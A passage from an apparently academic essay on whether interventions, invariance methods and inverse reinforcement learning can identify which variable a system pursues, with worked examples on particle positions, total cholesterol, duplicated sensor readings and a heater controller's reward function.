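Setting P1 to 0 changes one variable in the first description and two in the second, while setting C to 4 does the reverse. Whether an intervention changes only one thing therefore depends on which variables the experimenter has chosen. The system's laws give no reason to prefer either description, since C and D also keep their values until something changes them.

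This does not make any new goals inseparable. Suppose a device keeps C at 7 by moving the first particle. If somebody moves the second particle from 3 to 5, the device will move the first from 2 to 1. An observer who ran Powers's test for the controlled variable on only the two positions would conclude that the device was controlling neither, but if they tested C, they would find that it had stayed at 7. Interventions can show that a system is pursuing an odd-looking mixture of variables, but not that the mixture is odd, because someone who started with C and D would see it as a single variable.

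Spirtes considers a physical reason to prefer the positions. The particles are in separate places, and C and D each depend on both positions. To set C to 4 without changing D, an experimenter must move both particles simultaneously, and the right distance for each depends on where the other is. Spirtes argues that no mechanism could do this reliably, because a signal would have to travel between the particles faster than light. The argument seems weaker against changing C by a fixed amount. Two devices with synchronised clocks could move the first particle 2 units to the left and the second 1 unit to the right, which would lower C by 3 and leave D unchanged wherever the particles started.

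Even if spatial separation favours the positions, Spirtes thinks it seldom helps with the systems that people most want to understand. IQ and an authoritarian personality are features of the same person, and GDP and inflation are features of the same economy, so neither pair occupies separate regions of space. The standard theory also doesn't require anyone to produce an intervention reliably, or even deliberately. If a change to C alone happens by coincidence, the theory's predictions still apply. People who pass a law or give a patient therapy usually don't know beforehand which variable, if any, their action will change on its own.

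### Whether interventions or simplicity can select variables

*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of others plus a background term. The result suggests that no set of causal variables is the correct one, and Eberhardt calls the indistinguishability "quite general" in this class of models. Eberhardt then asks how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler causal systems, could help select one set over another.

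Eberhardt assumes that the system settles into an equilibrium after each intervention. This assumption makes the variables easier to identify. If they remain unidentified even then, studying equilibria won't help when an intervention makes the system diverge. Eberhardt leaves open whether the results also hold for models that draw new chance factors at every step. Eberhardt's earlier paper *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (2013) gives an example in which the causal structure remains underdetermined even after every possible experiment.

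The two particles show why interventions alone may not be enough to tell a natural feature from a gerrymandered one. An experimenter who can put both particles anywhere can produce every combination of P1 and P2, and therefore every combination of C and D. The same states are reachable under both descriptions, which differ only in which changes involve a single variable. Limits on the equipment could make one description more convenient. An experimenter whose only lever moves the first particle would probably use the positions. But another experimenter could gear the particles together so that the second always moves half as far as the first, in the opposite direction. The lever would then change C and leave D unchanged, except briefly while the gears lag.

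A preference for simplicity can do somewhat more. Suppose P1 and P2 start as independent draws from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. C and D then have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other. Spirtes argues that they have no common cause either, because the positions make up C and D rather than causing them. A researcher who wanted causally unconnected variables to be statistically independent would therefore choose the positions over C and D. But the sum P1 + P2 and the difference P1 − P2 are also independent of each other, and both stay constant until something moves a particle. In linear systems with normal distributions, as Spirtes notes, infinitely many descriptions meet this requirement, so the preference rules out C and D but doesn't single out the positions.

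Simplicity favors the original variables more clearly in another of Spirtes's examples. Here a variable A causes a variable B, and the same kind of mixing turns the single arrow from A to B into a feedback loop between the two new variables. Spirtes draws the practical conclusion that the "wrong" variables make causal structure harder to discover. This is a good reason for a researcher to avoid them, but it doesn't follow that a system with a goal must be pursuing one of the researcher's preferred variables, and the device that kept C at 7 was not pursuing one.

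### Deciding what an action intervenes on

If the variables determine what counts as a single intervention, an experimenter needs a rule for matching actions in the world with interventions in a model. One natural rule is that an action intervenes on a variable if it changes that variable in the intended way and leaves the model's other mechanisms unchanged. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) prove that this rule is circular. Under it, no action can refute a causal model that fits the passive observations.

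The paper illustrates the problem with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that forcing B to equal 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A now always equals 1. Sofia objects that Omar must have intervened on A as well. She accepts the test only when Omar finds an action that leaves A unchanged, so her prediction can't fail. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that any rule satisfying four intuitive requirements is circular, so a rule under which models can fail must violate at least one of them.

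People trying to identify a goal can argue as Sofia does. If someone moves the coin and the character goes elsewhere, a defender of the coin goal can reply that the move must have changed something besides the coin. That may be true, but the defender needs a reason to believe it other than the failed prediction. In the thermostat example, ordinary knowledge about lamps provides such a reason, whatever the thermostat does next.

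### Total cholesterol

C and D together preserve all the information about the particles, but C alone doesn't. If somebody sets C to 4, the positions may be 0 and 4, 2 and 0, or any other pair for which 2P1 + P2 = 4. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call the manipulation of such a variable ambiguous, and their main example is total cholesterol.

Total cholesterol is made up of low-density cholesterol (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density cholesterol (HDL), which protects against it. Spirtes and Scheines simplify each to "low" or "high" and assign made-up probabilities.

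| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

A doctor who brings a patient's total to medium may leave the patient with a risk of 0.1 or of 0.8. In the example, 20 per cent of people have high HDL and, independently, 40 per cent have high LDL, so the population's average risk is about 0.48. Setting the total to medium can therefore put the patient's risk above or below that average.

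A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. If the drug produced medium total cholesterol through high HDL in half the patients and through high LDL in the other half, the measured risk would be 0.45, which is not the risk of any patient in the trial. A drug that produced a different mix would give a different figure. Spirtes and Scheines consider it more honest to report the whole range of possible effects, or to answer "can't tell".

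"Medium total cholesterol" is a disjunctive condition, like "grue". It covers both people with high HDL and low LDL and people with low HDL and high LDL. Yet it doesn't look gerrymandered, because a laboratory can report total cholesterol as one number, and people once thought that high cholesterol itself caused heart attacks. Unlike with "grue", experimenters can test the cases where the parts of the disjunction behave differently. With drugs that change HDL and LDL in different proportions, they can find out that the total combines two variables with opposite effects.

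But the total isn't always a bad variable. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total, and is 0.3 for a medium total no matter how it came about. Manipulating the total then has a definite effect on heart disease. It still has no definite effect on another disease in the example, which depends on HDL alone and has a probability of 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low.

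Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, show that tests of statistical independence can't by themselves reveal that a variable is a mixture. They suppose that HDL causes one disease, LDL causes another, and researchers have measured only the two diseases and total cholesterol. The diseases are independent of each other, but become dependent among people with the same total, since someone with a medium total and low HDL must have high LDL. A standard search algorithm takes this pattern as a sign that the two diseases both cause the total, when in fact the total's components cause the diseases.

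Casini and colleagues propose looking at the shocks, or independent chance influences, behind each variable. A genuine effect of the two diseases would normally have its own shock, from whatever else affects it. Total cholesterol has none, because HDL and LDL completely determine it, and every shock to either of them also reaches one of the diseases. Given some further assumptions, researchers can infer from the missing shock that the total is a mixture. The statistical techniques for recovering shocks work only on data that aren't normally distributed, and this test also requires measured effects of both kinds of cholesterol. If researchers have measured only one of the diseases, they may have to add more variables before they can tell whether the total is a mixture.

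### Well-defined interventions

Dong's account of well-defined interventions lets us criticise a variable without first deciding whether it is natural. An intervention on X is well-defined, relative to some effect Y, if two conditions hold. First, X must have a sufficiently definite effect on Y under ideal interventions, which change Y only through X and are unrelated to Y's other causes. Second, researchers must be able to work out that effect from the intervention they actually have. The ideal interventions need only be conceivable, so the first condition doesn't depend on what researchers can carry out in practice.

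In the original example, total cholesterol fails the first condition because even an ideal intervention could set it to medium in ways that have very different effects on heart disease. Dong calls such a variable heterogeneous, and recommends replacing it with its components if the ambiguity is too great. Holding HDL fixed while changing the total would not remove the ambiguity in the total itself, since this is an intervention on LDL. But Dong thinks some ambiguity may be worth accepting, because coarse variables are often easier to measure and support more general conclusions than fine ones.

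Different interventions on a variable can give inconsistent results because the variable is heterogeneous or because the interventions have side effects. Dong discusses an argument by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman that interventions on obesity are not well-defined, because reducing it through exercise and through diet would have different effects on mortality. Dong replies that exercise may also affect mortality in ways unrelated to obesity. If researchers can estimate this side effect and subtract it, they may find that obesity itself has a consistent effect. The same distinction applies to testing a goal. If two ways of moving the coin lead to different behaviour, "the coin's position" may be too coarse a variable, or one of the methods may have disturbed something else.

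Dong's account works well for cholesterol, where adding two quantities destroys information, but less well for Spirtes's particles. Suppose a bell rings whenever P1 is above 1. Setting C to 4 has no definite effect on the bell, because P1 may end up at 0 or at 2. But once D is also in the model, an ideal intervention on C leaves D unchanged, and each pair of values for C and D determines whether the bell rings. C alone fails the test, but C and D together pass it, just as the two positions do.

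Dong regards the choice of variables as largely pragmatic and dependent on the study. *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* similarly argues that scientists should justify their choices by the limits of their measurements, data and modelling techniques. These are sensible reasons for choosing how to describe a system, but they are weak evidence about its goal, because a system need not pursue whatever its observers find easiest to measure.

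Dong's test doesn't favour the coin over the coxit either. Dong also counts a variable as heterogeneous if it has different effects in different contexts. If the program is pursuing the coin, the coxit is heterogeneous, because moving it will change the character's route in every level that anyone can build, but not in larger levels, where the coxit is the exit. If the program is pursuing the coxit, the coin is heterogeneous instead, because moving it makes no difference in the larger levels. An observer would therefore have to know the program's goal already to know which variable has the uniform effect.

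## What do invariance methods return when two targets never come apart?

Moving things around can't separate the coin from the coxit, but an observer may also have a record of what people rewarded. Statisticians use invariance methods to work out which features of the world such a record depends on. They take data from several environments and look for the variables whose relation to a target, Y (here a reward or a rating), stays the same in all of them.

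Suppose a tenant rates the warmth of a room every hour, and someone later trains a heating program on the ratings, Y. The ratings depend on the room's temperature, T, if the tenant goes by how the room feels, or on the thermostat's reading, R, if the tenant looks at the display. An analyst with a log of T, R and Y from several seasons wants to know which one the ratings depend on.

These methods find causes of Y, so if Y is something the system does, they return what the system reacts to rather than what it pursues. If a commuter takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is bad, to keep a coat dry, an invariance method applied to a record of umbrella use would return the forecast. Control systems raise a further problem because their actions change what they react to. A thermostat's heating depends on the temperature reading, and the reading depends on the heating. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen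 (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, assume that no such loop runs through Y and leave open how far their approach extends to feedback in general. Ratings that a tenant gave before anyone trained the program avoid both problems.

### Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction, the method that Peters and colleagues propose, relies on the fact that the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same when people change other parts of a system but not the mechanism that produces Y. The tenant's ratings may be lower in winter, but a tenant who rates by how warm a room feels will rate an 18-degree room the same way in any season.

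The analyst first lists every set of features that might be the full set of direct causes, including the empty set. For each set A, the analyst tests whether Y is independent of the environment given the features in A. In other words, once we know those features, does knowing the season tell us anything more about the rating? The analyst rejects the sets that fail and accepts the rest. The output is the intersection of the accepted sets, meaning the features that belong to all of them:

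Ĉ = ⋂ {A : the test does not reject A}.

For example, let T and Y be deviations from their averages, and suppose the tenant goes by feel, so Y equals T plus random noise with a variance of 1. The landlord reads each rating and writes down a score, L, which equals Y plus more noise with a variance of 1. The variance of T is 1 in spring and 4 in winter. For each set, the table gives the best linear prediction of Y and the variance it leaves unexplained.

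| Set | Spring | Winter | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0, leaving 2 | 0, leaving 5 | Reject |
| {T} | T, leaving 1 | T, leaving 1 | Accept |
| {L} | 0.67L, leaving 0.67 | 0.83L, leaving 0.83 | Reject |
| {T, L} | 0.5T + 0.5L, leaving 0.5 | 0.5T + 0.5L, leaving 0.5 | Accept |

The landlord's score is a consequence of the rating, but {T, L} still passes because the landlord scores the same way in both seasons. Taking the intersection removes L and leaves {T}, which is correct.

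If C* is the true set of direct causes and each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with a probability of at most α, then

P(Ĉ ⊆ C*) ≥ 1 − α.

The test accepts C* with a probability of at least 1 − α, and whenever it does, the intersection contains nothing outside C*. With α at 0.05, the method therefore returns a false cause at most 5 per cent of the time, however many sets the analyst tests. The basic version assumes that no environment changes the mechanism behind Y and that no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes. It also needs a sound test, which can be hard to find. In one set of simulations with a sample size of 1,000, Patel (2026, *What Environment Invariance Identifies*) found that a version of the method returned an average of 0.38 false causes per run because the test sometimes rejected the true set.

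The method avoids false causes by often returning very little. With only one environment, the empty set always passes, so the output is empty. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) describes applying the method to the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 samples each with one gene deleted. It found only eight effects of one gene on another, six of which were strong in the deletion experiments.

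Assuming linear equations and normally distributed noise, Peters and colleagues give three conditions, any one of which guarantees that the method would find every direct cause with unlimited data.

- For each feature, some experiment fixes that feature alone, at a value other than its usual average.
- For each feature, some experiment shifts or rescales the random noise in that feature alone.
- A single second environment shifts or rescales the noise in all the features at once, by random amounts that are independent of one another.

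Less may be enough. For some causal structures, they prove that one intervention on the right cause almost always identifies all of them.

### Two identical features

Now suppose the log also contains the sensor's reading, R, and the sensor was perfect throughout, so R equals T in every record. The sets {T}, {R} and {T, R} then predict the rating equally well in both seasons, and the test accepts all three. Because {T} and {R} share no features, the intersection of the accepted sets is empty. The method identified T from the same data before R was added.

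No experiment here acts on the reading R alone. Heating the room changes the temperature T, and R changes with it. To meet the first condition, somebody would have to fix R while T varied, for instance by jamming the display. Shifting the noise in R, for instance by putting a lamp beside the sensor, would also make R differ from T. Rescaling the noise has no effect, because a perfect sensor's noise is zero and so is any multiple of it. The conditions that involve rescaling must therefore assume that every feature has some noise of its own.

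Duplicates are only one possible cause of an empty result. The output is also empty if the environments are too alike. Bühlmann explains that if an environment affects Y directly, the test will usually reject every set once there are enough data. The output is then empty by convention.

Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, recover more information by using defining sets. A defining set shares at least one member with every accepted set, and loses this property if any member is removed. The test accepts the true set of causes with a probability of at least 1 − α, and whenever it does, each defining set contains at least one true cause. In the heating example, {T} and {R} are both accepted, so the only defining set is {T, R}. The analyst learns that the ratings depend on the temperature, the reading or both, but can't tell which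 from the data.

Li and Goeman (2026), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, generalise this idea. For any set B that an analyst cares about, they compute

t(B) = min |A ∩ B|, taken over all accepted sets A,

which is the smallest number of members that B shares with any accepted set. With a probability of at least 1 − α, every B contains at least t(B) true causes. For the duplicates, t is 1 for {T, R} but 0 for {T} and for {R}. The defining sets are the smallest sets with a bound of 1. In one of their simulations, where eight of ten features were causes, the original method named only one of them. The new bound showed, with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain group of four features contained at least three causes, which was exactly right.

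Li and Goeman also offer a looser standard, which limits the expected share of false discoveries instead of trying to avoid them all. A long list of discoveries might then include both T and R, since one false entry would be a small share of it, but the list wouldn't show which of the two was false.

Another way to avoid an empty answer can fail with duplicates. In *Invariant Ancestry Search*, Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022) point out that the intersection may be empty even with unlimited data, because two accepted sets may have no members in common. They propose taking the union of the minimal invariant sets, which are those that contain no smaller invariant set, and prove that this union contains only direct or indirect causes of Y. For the duplicates, the union is {T, R}. This is correct if the tenant reads the display, because the temperature then affects the rating through the reading,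 but wrong if the tenant goes by feel, because the reading then has no effect on the rating. The proof assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the causal structure requires it. Perfect duplicates violate this assumption, because once R is known, T adds nothing to the prediction of Y, even when T is the direct cause.

### Infant mortality and under-five mortality

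Heinze-Deml and colleagues applied their version of the method to national fertility rates, using United Nations data. They considered nine possible causes, including two measures of child mortality, and treated six continents as environments. At α = 0.1, the test accepted three sets:

- under-five mortality alone;
- infant mortality, imports and the urban share of the population;
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and GDP per person.

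The intersection of the three accepted sets is empty, but there are seven defining sets. Each includes under-five mortality, the only member of the first accepted set, and at least one variable from each of the other two. Infant mortality belongs to both of those, so one defining set consists of the two mortality rates. Each of the other six contains under-five mortality, either imports or the urban share, and one of education spending, exports or GDP per person.

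The accepted models can still support useful predictions. Heinze-Deml and colleagues started from Nigeria's 1993 figures and varied one mortality rate at a time. The accepted models did not all predict an effect on fertility, because some omit one rate and some omit the other. When both rates varied together, every accepted model predicted that fertility would rise with mortality. A government planning a policy that reduces both rates therefore doesn't need to know which of them matters.

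In another check, Heinze-Deml and colleagues left out one continent at a time and predicted how fertility in its countries had changed between 1973 and 2008. Intervals meant to contain the true change at least 80 per cent of the time did so 88 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a standard machine-learning method that used all nine features. This supports the accepted models as predictors but doesn't prove that the list of possible causes was complete. The researchers acknowledge that it may not have been, and mention the spread of new ideas as a factor that is harder to measure.

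Every infant death also counts towards under-five mortality, but deaths between the first and fifth birthdays can change independently of infant deaths. A vaccination campaign for toddlers could therefore separate the infant and under-five mortality rates, and more data might too.

### Why no method can choose between exact duplicates

If the candidates are exact duplicates, no method can identify the cause using only data from reachable environments. A better method might find it in other cases where the intersection is empty.

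Let H1 be the hypothesis that the ratings depend on T, and H2 the hypothesis that they depend on R in the same way. Suppose that in every reachable environment e, all the observable data have the same distribution under both:

P(data | H1, e) = P(data | H2, e).

This is true here because R equals T in every such environment, so a tenant who goes by feel and one who reads the display would produce the same ratings. A method is a rule that turns data, and possibly random numbers, into an answer. If its inputs have the same distribution under H1 and H2, it gives each answer with the same probability under both.

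Choosing each experiment based on earlier results doesn't help tell the two hypotheses apart. The analyst picks the first experiment before seeing any data, so the choice can't depend on which hypothesis is true. The results then have the same distribution under both hypotheses, so the choice of the second experiment does too, and the same reasoning applies to every later experiment.

A method that answers "T" with probability q is right with probability q under H1 and with probability at most 1 − q under H2. At least one of these is no more than one half, so no method can guarantee a better than even chance of being right. Under Bayes' rule, the data leave the odds between H1 and H2 unchanged. If a method still reports T with high confidence, that confidence must come from something other than the data.

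A method can still report anything that is true under both hypotheses, such as how much the ratings rise per degree, or that at least one of T and R is a cause. Peters and colleagues likewise say that their approach can identify at most the features that all possible solutions share.

Features that have matched only in the data so far may still differ elsewhere. Bühlmann notes that invariance tests cover only the environments in the data, which are typically a much smaller class than the environments where people will use the predictions.

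### The identification theorems of 2026

Several papers from 2026 prove that data from different environments can identify the causes of Y. Each theorem has a condition that exact duplicates violate, so these results are consistent with the general limit.

Patel proves that, under three assumptions, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of Y and none of its consequences, so the direct causes form the smallest invariant set. The first assumption is that no environment changes the mechanism behind Y. The second is that any set containing a consequence of Y fails in some pair of environments. The landlord's score violated this assumption because the landlord never changed how they scored, so {T, L} passed. The third, which Patel calls parent activation, is that any set lacking one of the direct causes also fails somewhere. If the ratings depend on T, duplicates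 violate this assumption, because {R} lacks a direct cause but never fails. The guarantee that the intersection contains no false causes still holds, because it needs only the first assumption.

Patel also ran simulations in which the environments disturbed the causes of Y strongly, weakly or too little to identify them. The overlap between the output and the true causes, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.41 to 0.15 and then to 0.03. The method mostly returned almost nothing rather than a wrong answer. Patel's other rule, which chooses the smallest accepted set, would be riskier with duplicates. It breaks ties in favour of the set that predicts better, but {T} and {R} predict equally well, so the choice would depend on an arbitrary detail of the software, such as which column came first.

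*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) treats each feature as either part of a stable mechanism that produces Y or merely associated with Y. One of its conditions for identifying the stable features rules out cases where other features exactly make up for a missing one in every environment, as a perfect reading does for a missing temperature. Its theorem on finding the right set of features also requires that no combination of them be almost constantly zero, but T − R is always zero when the reading is perfect.

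If the data columns for T and R are identical and the prior treats all features alike, {T} and {R} have the same posterior probability. Zhang, Shen and Zhang prove a similar result for irrelevant features, which have no connection with Y in any environment. Adding them to the stable set leaves it invariant, and the settings of the prior can determine whether the method favors the smaller or the larger set. The data therefore identify only a class of equivalent sets, and the choice within that class depends on the prior.

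Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, propose one procedure for data that can identify all the causes and another for data that can't. The second procedure takes each feature in turn and searches for the most nearly invariant set that leaves it out. If even that set is clearly not invariant, the feature must be a cause. When R and T are duplicates, {R} and {T} are both perfectly invariant, and each leaves out the other feature. The procedure therefore can't identify either feature as a cause, which is also the older method's result.

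### Invariant risk minimization

Some methods always produce a predictor, even when the data can't determine which features it should use. The best known is invariant risk minimization, which Martin Arjovsky and others introduced in 2019. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb describe it as a search for a way of summarising the features (a representation) that lets the same prediction rule have the smallest error in every environment.

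T, R and any weighted average of the two are all such representations for the duplicates. Patel proves that whether a representation is invariant depends only on the information it carries, and these all carry the same information as long as R equals T. The training objective therefore can't favour one over another.

A simple linear predictor shows where the choice comes from. Let the predicted rating be aT + cR, with T and R again measured as deviations from their averages. When R equals T, this is (a + c)T, so every measure of error or invariance depends only on the sum a + c, and the best sum is 1. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Since a and c affect the error in the same way, each step changes them by the same amount, and the difference between them keeps its initial value. A penalty on large weights can also affect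 how the sum is split between a and c. The table gives each feature's share of the final prediction.

| How training chooses the weights | Share from T | Share from R |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from a = 0, c = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gradient descent from a = 0.8, c = 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Smallest sum of squared weights | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, with R in degrees Fahrenheit | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Smallest sum of absolute weights, with R in Fahrenheit | 0 | 1 |

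The last two rows differ from the third partly because a deviation in Fahrenheit is 1.8 times as large as in Celsius, so a smaller weight has the same effect. Unless the analyst rescales the features first, the penalty favours the reading because of the display's units, not because of a considered preference for simpler explanations.

All five predictors have the same error as long as the sensor is perfect. Suppose a lamp then makes the reading 5 degrees too high. A predictor with weight only on R is wrong by 5 points if the ratings depend on the temperature, and one with weight only on T is wrong by 5 points if they depend on the reading. A predictor with equal weights is wrong by 2.5 points in either case, so it halves the worst-case error when nobody knows which hypothesis is true.

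Invariant risk minimization also has problems unrelated to duplicates. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb note that it isn't generally guaranteed to find the causes, even in linear problems, and that its results can depend on the starting point and tuning. In Patel's simulations with 1,000 features and four true causes, a linear version returned four false causes per run and no true ones, even at the largest sample size. Linear invariant causal prediction found half of the true causes there and returned no false ones. These tests were small and used artificial data, but the results are consistent with the difference in design, since only invariant causal prediction can return no answer.

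### When two features almost always match

Real sensors have errors, so a temperature and its reading are more likely to be near duplicates than exact ones. Unlike exact duplicates, near duplicates can be separated with enough data, so the question is how much data that takes.

Suppose the reading is wrong in one case out of 1,000, and the cases are independent. The probability that n cases contain no error is 0.999ⁿ. For 1,000 cases this is 0.37, so more than a third of logs of that length would make the sensor look perfect. The analyst needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error, because 0.999ⁿ must be no more than 0.05.

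Errors are often not independent. If somebody leaves a lamp on for four days, it spoils about 100 hourly readings in a row. Suppose the reading is still wrong in one hour out of 1,000, but always in runs of 100 hours. A run then begins about once in 100,000 hours, and it would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, compared with about four months to see an error if the errors were independent.

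An error must also be large enough to show up in the ratings. Suppose the noise in the ratings has a standard deviation of 1 point, and each degree changes the rating by 1 point. If the sensor is wrong by 5 degrees, the two hypotheses predict ratings 5 points apart, and one case is usually enough to tell which is true. If it is wrong by half a degree, each such case typically multiplies the odds in favour of the true hypothesis by e^0.125, or about 1.13. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would then take about 24 errors, and therefore about 24,000 cases.

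Invariant causal prediction tests only for differences between environments, so a few sensor errors scattered evenly across the seasons may have little effect on its result. But Peters and colleagues allow an analyst to split the data by any variable that Y doesn't influence, and the tenant's rating doesn't influence the sensor's error. The analyst can therefore put the hours when T and R match in one environment and the hours when they differ in another. If the ratings depend on the temperature and the sensor reads 5 degrees too high in the second environment, the same reading goes with ratings 5 points lower there than in the first. The test then rejects {R}, and the method returns {T}.

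In Patel's analysis, the sample needed to guarantee the right answer grows at least in proportion to 1/γ, where γ is the least amount by which any non-invariant set in the search departs from invariance. A nearly perfect sensor makes the two targets near duplicates, so γ is tiny and the required sample is huge but finite. If the sensor is perfect, the targets are exact duplicates and {R} doesn't depart from invariance at all, so no sample is large enough.

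If 3,000 independent cases contain no error, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about one in 1,000. As with the outdoor sensor that nobody had heated, this bound applies only to the conditions the data came from.

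## Does watching an agent in many environments pin down its reward function?

Often we have a record of what an agent did but not of its rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from such a record, usually by assuming that the agent (the "expert") acts optimally. Rudolf Kalman raised a version of the problem for control systems in 1964, and economists took it up in the 1970s to work out people's utility functions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain why imitating the expert isn't enough to predict what it would do in changed surroundings. That prediction requires the expert's actual rewards, not just some rewards that fit its present behaviour.

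### Why one environment leaves many rewards possible

In the standard model, the agent is in some state s at each step and takes an action a. Together these determine the reward, r(s, a), and the probability of each next state. The agent maximises its total discounted reward, again with discount factor γ. An observer with a long enough record can learn how often the agent takes each action in each state and where the actions lead, so we assume that the observer knows everything except the rewards.

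A reward function that gives the same number everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Cao and colleagues avoid this trivial answer by assuming entropy regularisation, which gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The agent then takes every action some of the time. The odds between two actions are e^(d/λ), where d is the difference between the totals the agent expects from them and λ sets the size of the bonus, so the frequencies show how strongly the agent prefers one to the other.

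Even so, many rewards remain possible. Suppose a controller switches a heater on or off every hour, and the room will be warm in the next hour if the heater is on and cold if it is off. Let γ be 0.5 and λ be 1. A controller that earns a point for every warm hour will switch the heater on 62 per cent of the time, because a point in an hour's time is worth half a point now, and odds of e^0.5 to 1 are about 62 to 38. A controller that earns half a point for switching the heater on, and nothing for warmth, will do the same. A controller that earns a point for every cold hour and another for switching the heater on will also do the same, because switching it on earns a point but gives up a cold hour worth half a point now.

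Cao and colleagues prove that this always happens. If the observer picks any number v(s) for each state, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy π and makes v(s) the expected total from s onwards:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

T(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a, and the sum runs over all next states. With n states, n numbers therefore stay free. The heater problem has four unknown rewards, one for each pair of state and action, but the behaviour gives only two probabilities, those of switching the heater on when the room is cold and when it is warm. The two remaining degrees of freedom are a constant added to every reward and the trade-off between warmth and switching.

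Behaviour in a single environment determines the reward only up to potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions in tasks of fixed length, where the reward can also change arbitrarily on events of probability zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that no estimator can tell apart rewards that differ only in these ways. The reason is the same as for exact duplicates.

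### What other kinds of data leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues catalogue these ambiguities in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat a source of data as a function of the reward, so the data cannot distinguish two rewards that produce the same output. The table lists some of their results for a single environment and unlimited data.

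| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| An entropy-regularised policy | Potential shaping and redistribution between next states |
| Runs sampled from that policy | The same, plus all rewards on unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons between fragments of runs | Rewards on impossible steps |

Redistribution is possible when the reward may also depend on the next state. The agent's choices depend only on the average reward over the next states, so one next state can give more reward if another gives less and the average stays the same. A step with zero probability, such as one through a wall in the mouse's maze, can carry any reward. Suppose the controller would get 100 points for switching the heater on and finding the room cold an hour later. This never happens while the heater works, so the 100 points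 don't affect the controller's behavior. If somebody unplugged the heater, the controller would almost never switch to "off".

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a state and action have different consequences in a new environment than in the training environment, the policy learned in training is compatible with any expected reward for that state and action in the new environment.

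Comparisons between fragments are the most informative data in the table, partly because people's choices are noisy. If people choose the worse fragment more often when the two are close in value, the frequency of their mistakes shows how far apart the fragments are. Perfectly consistent choices would reveal only the order. But people can compare only possible fragments, so these data also leave the rewards on impossible steps undetermined.

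### Adding a second environment

Now suppose somebody unplugs the heater and the controller knows it. The weather then makes the room warm or cold in the next hour with equal probability, whatever the controller does.

| Reward per hour | Heater working: chooses "on" | Heater unplugged: chooses "on" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a warm room | 62% | 50% |
| 0.5 for choosing "on" | 62% | 62% |
| 1 for a cold room and 1 for choosing "on" | 62% | 73% |

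With the heater unplugged, the choice has no effect on the future, so the frequencies show the controller's reward for the choice itself. Comparing them with the frequencies for a working heater shows its reward for warmth.

Cao and colleagues state when two environments can do this. Let the environments have transition probabilities T and T̃ and discount factors γ and γ̃. They call the pair value-distinguishing if the equation

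w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for every state and action only when w or w̃ is constant. The left side is a change to the reward that leaves behaviour in one environment as it was, and the right side is such a change for the other environment. If only constant changes pass in both, then two experts with the same reward, one in each environment, determine that reward up to a constant.

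Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show how to check this condition by calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action a in each environment, they use a table T_a of the probabilities of moving from each current state (row) to each next state (column). They place the matrices I − γT_a for the two environments side by side, where I is the identity matrix, and stack these pairs for all the actions. The resulting matrix has 2|S| columns, where |S| is the number of states. The experts' behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that 2|S| − 1 of its rows are independent. The rank can never be 2|S|, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour.

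For the heater, the matrix is as follows.

| Action and state | Working: cold | Working: warm | Unplugged: cold | Unplugged: warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off, cold | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Off, warm | −0.5 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| On, cold | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| On, warm | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

Subtracting the "on" row from the "off" row gives the same result for a cold room as for a warm one, so one of the four rows is redundant. The rank is 3, which equals 2 × 2 − 1, so the two environments identify the reward up to a constant.

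The condition is often easy to meet. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair gave the required rank of 35. In a grid of 100 cells, changing how often the agent slipped into a neighbouring cell was enough, and so was changing only the discount factor.

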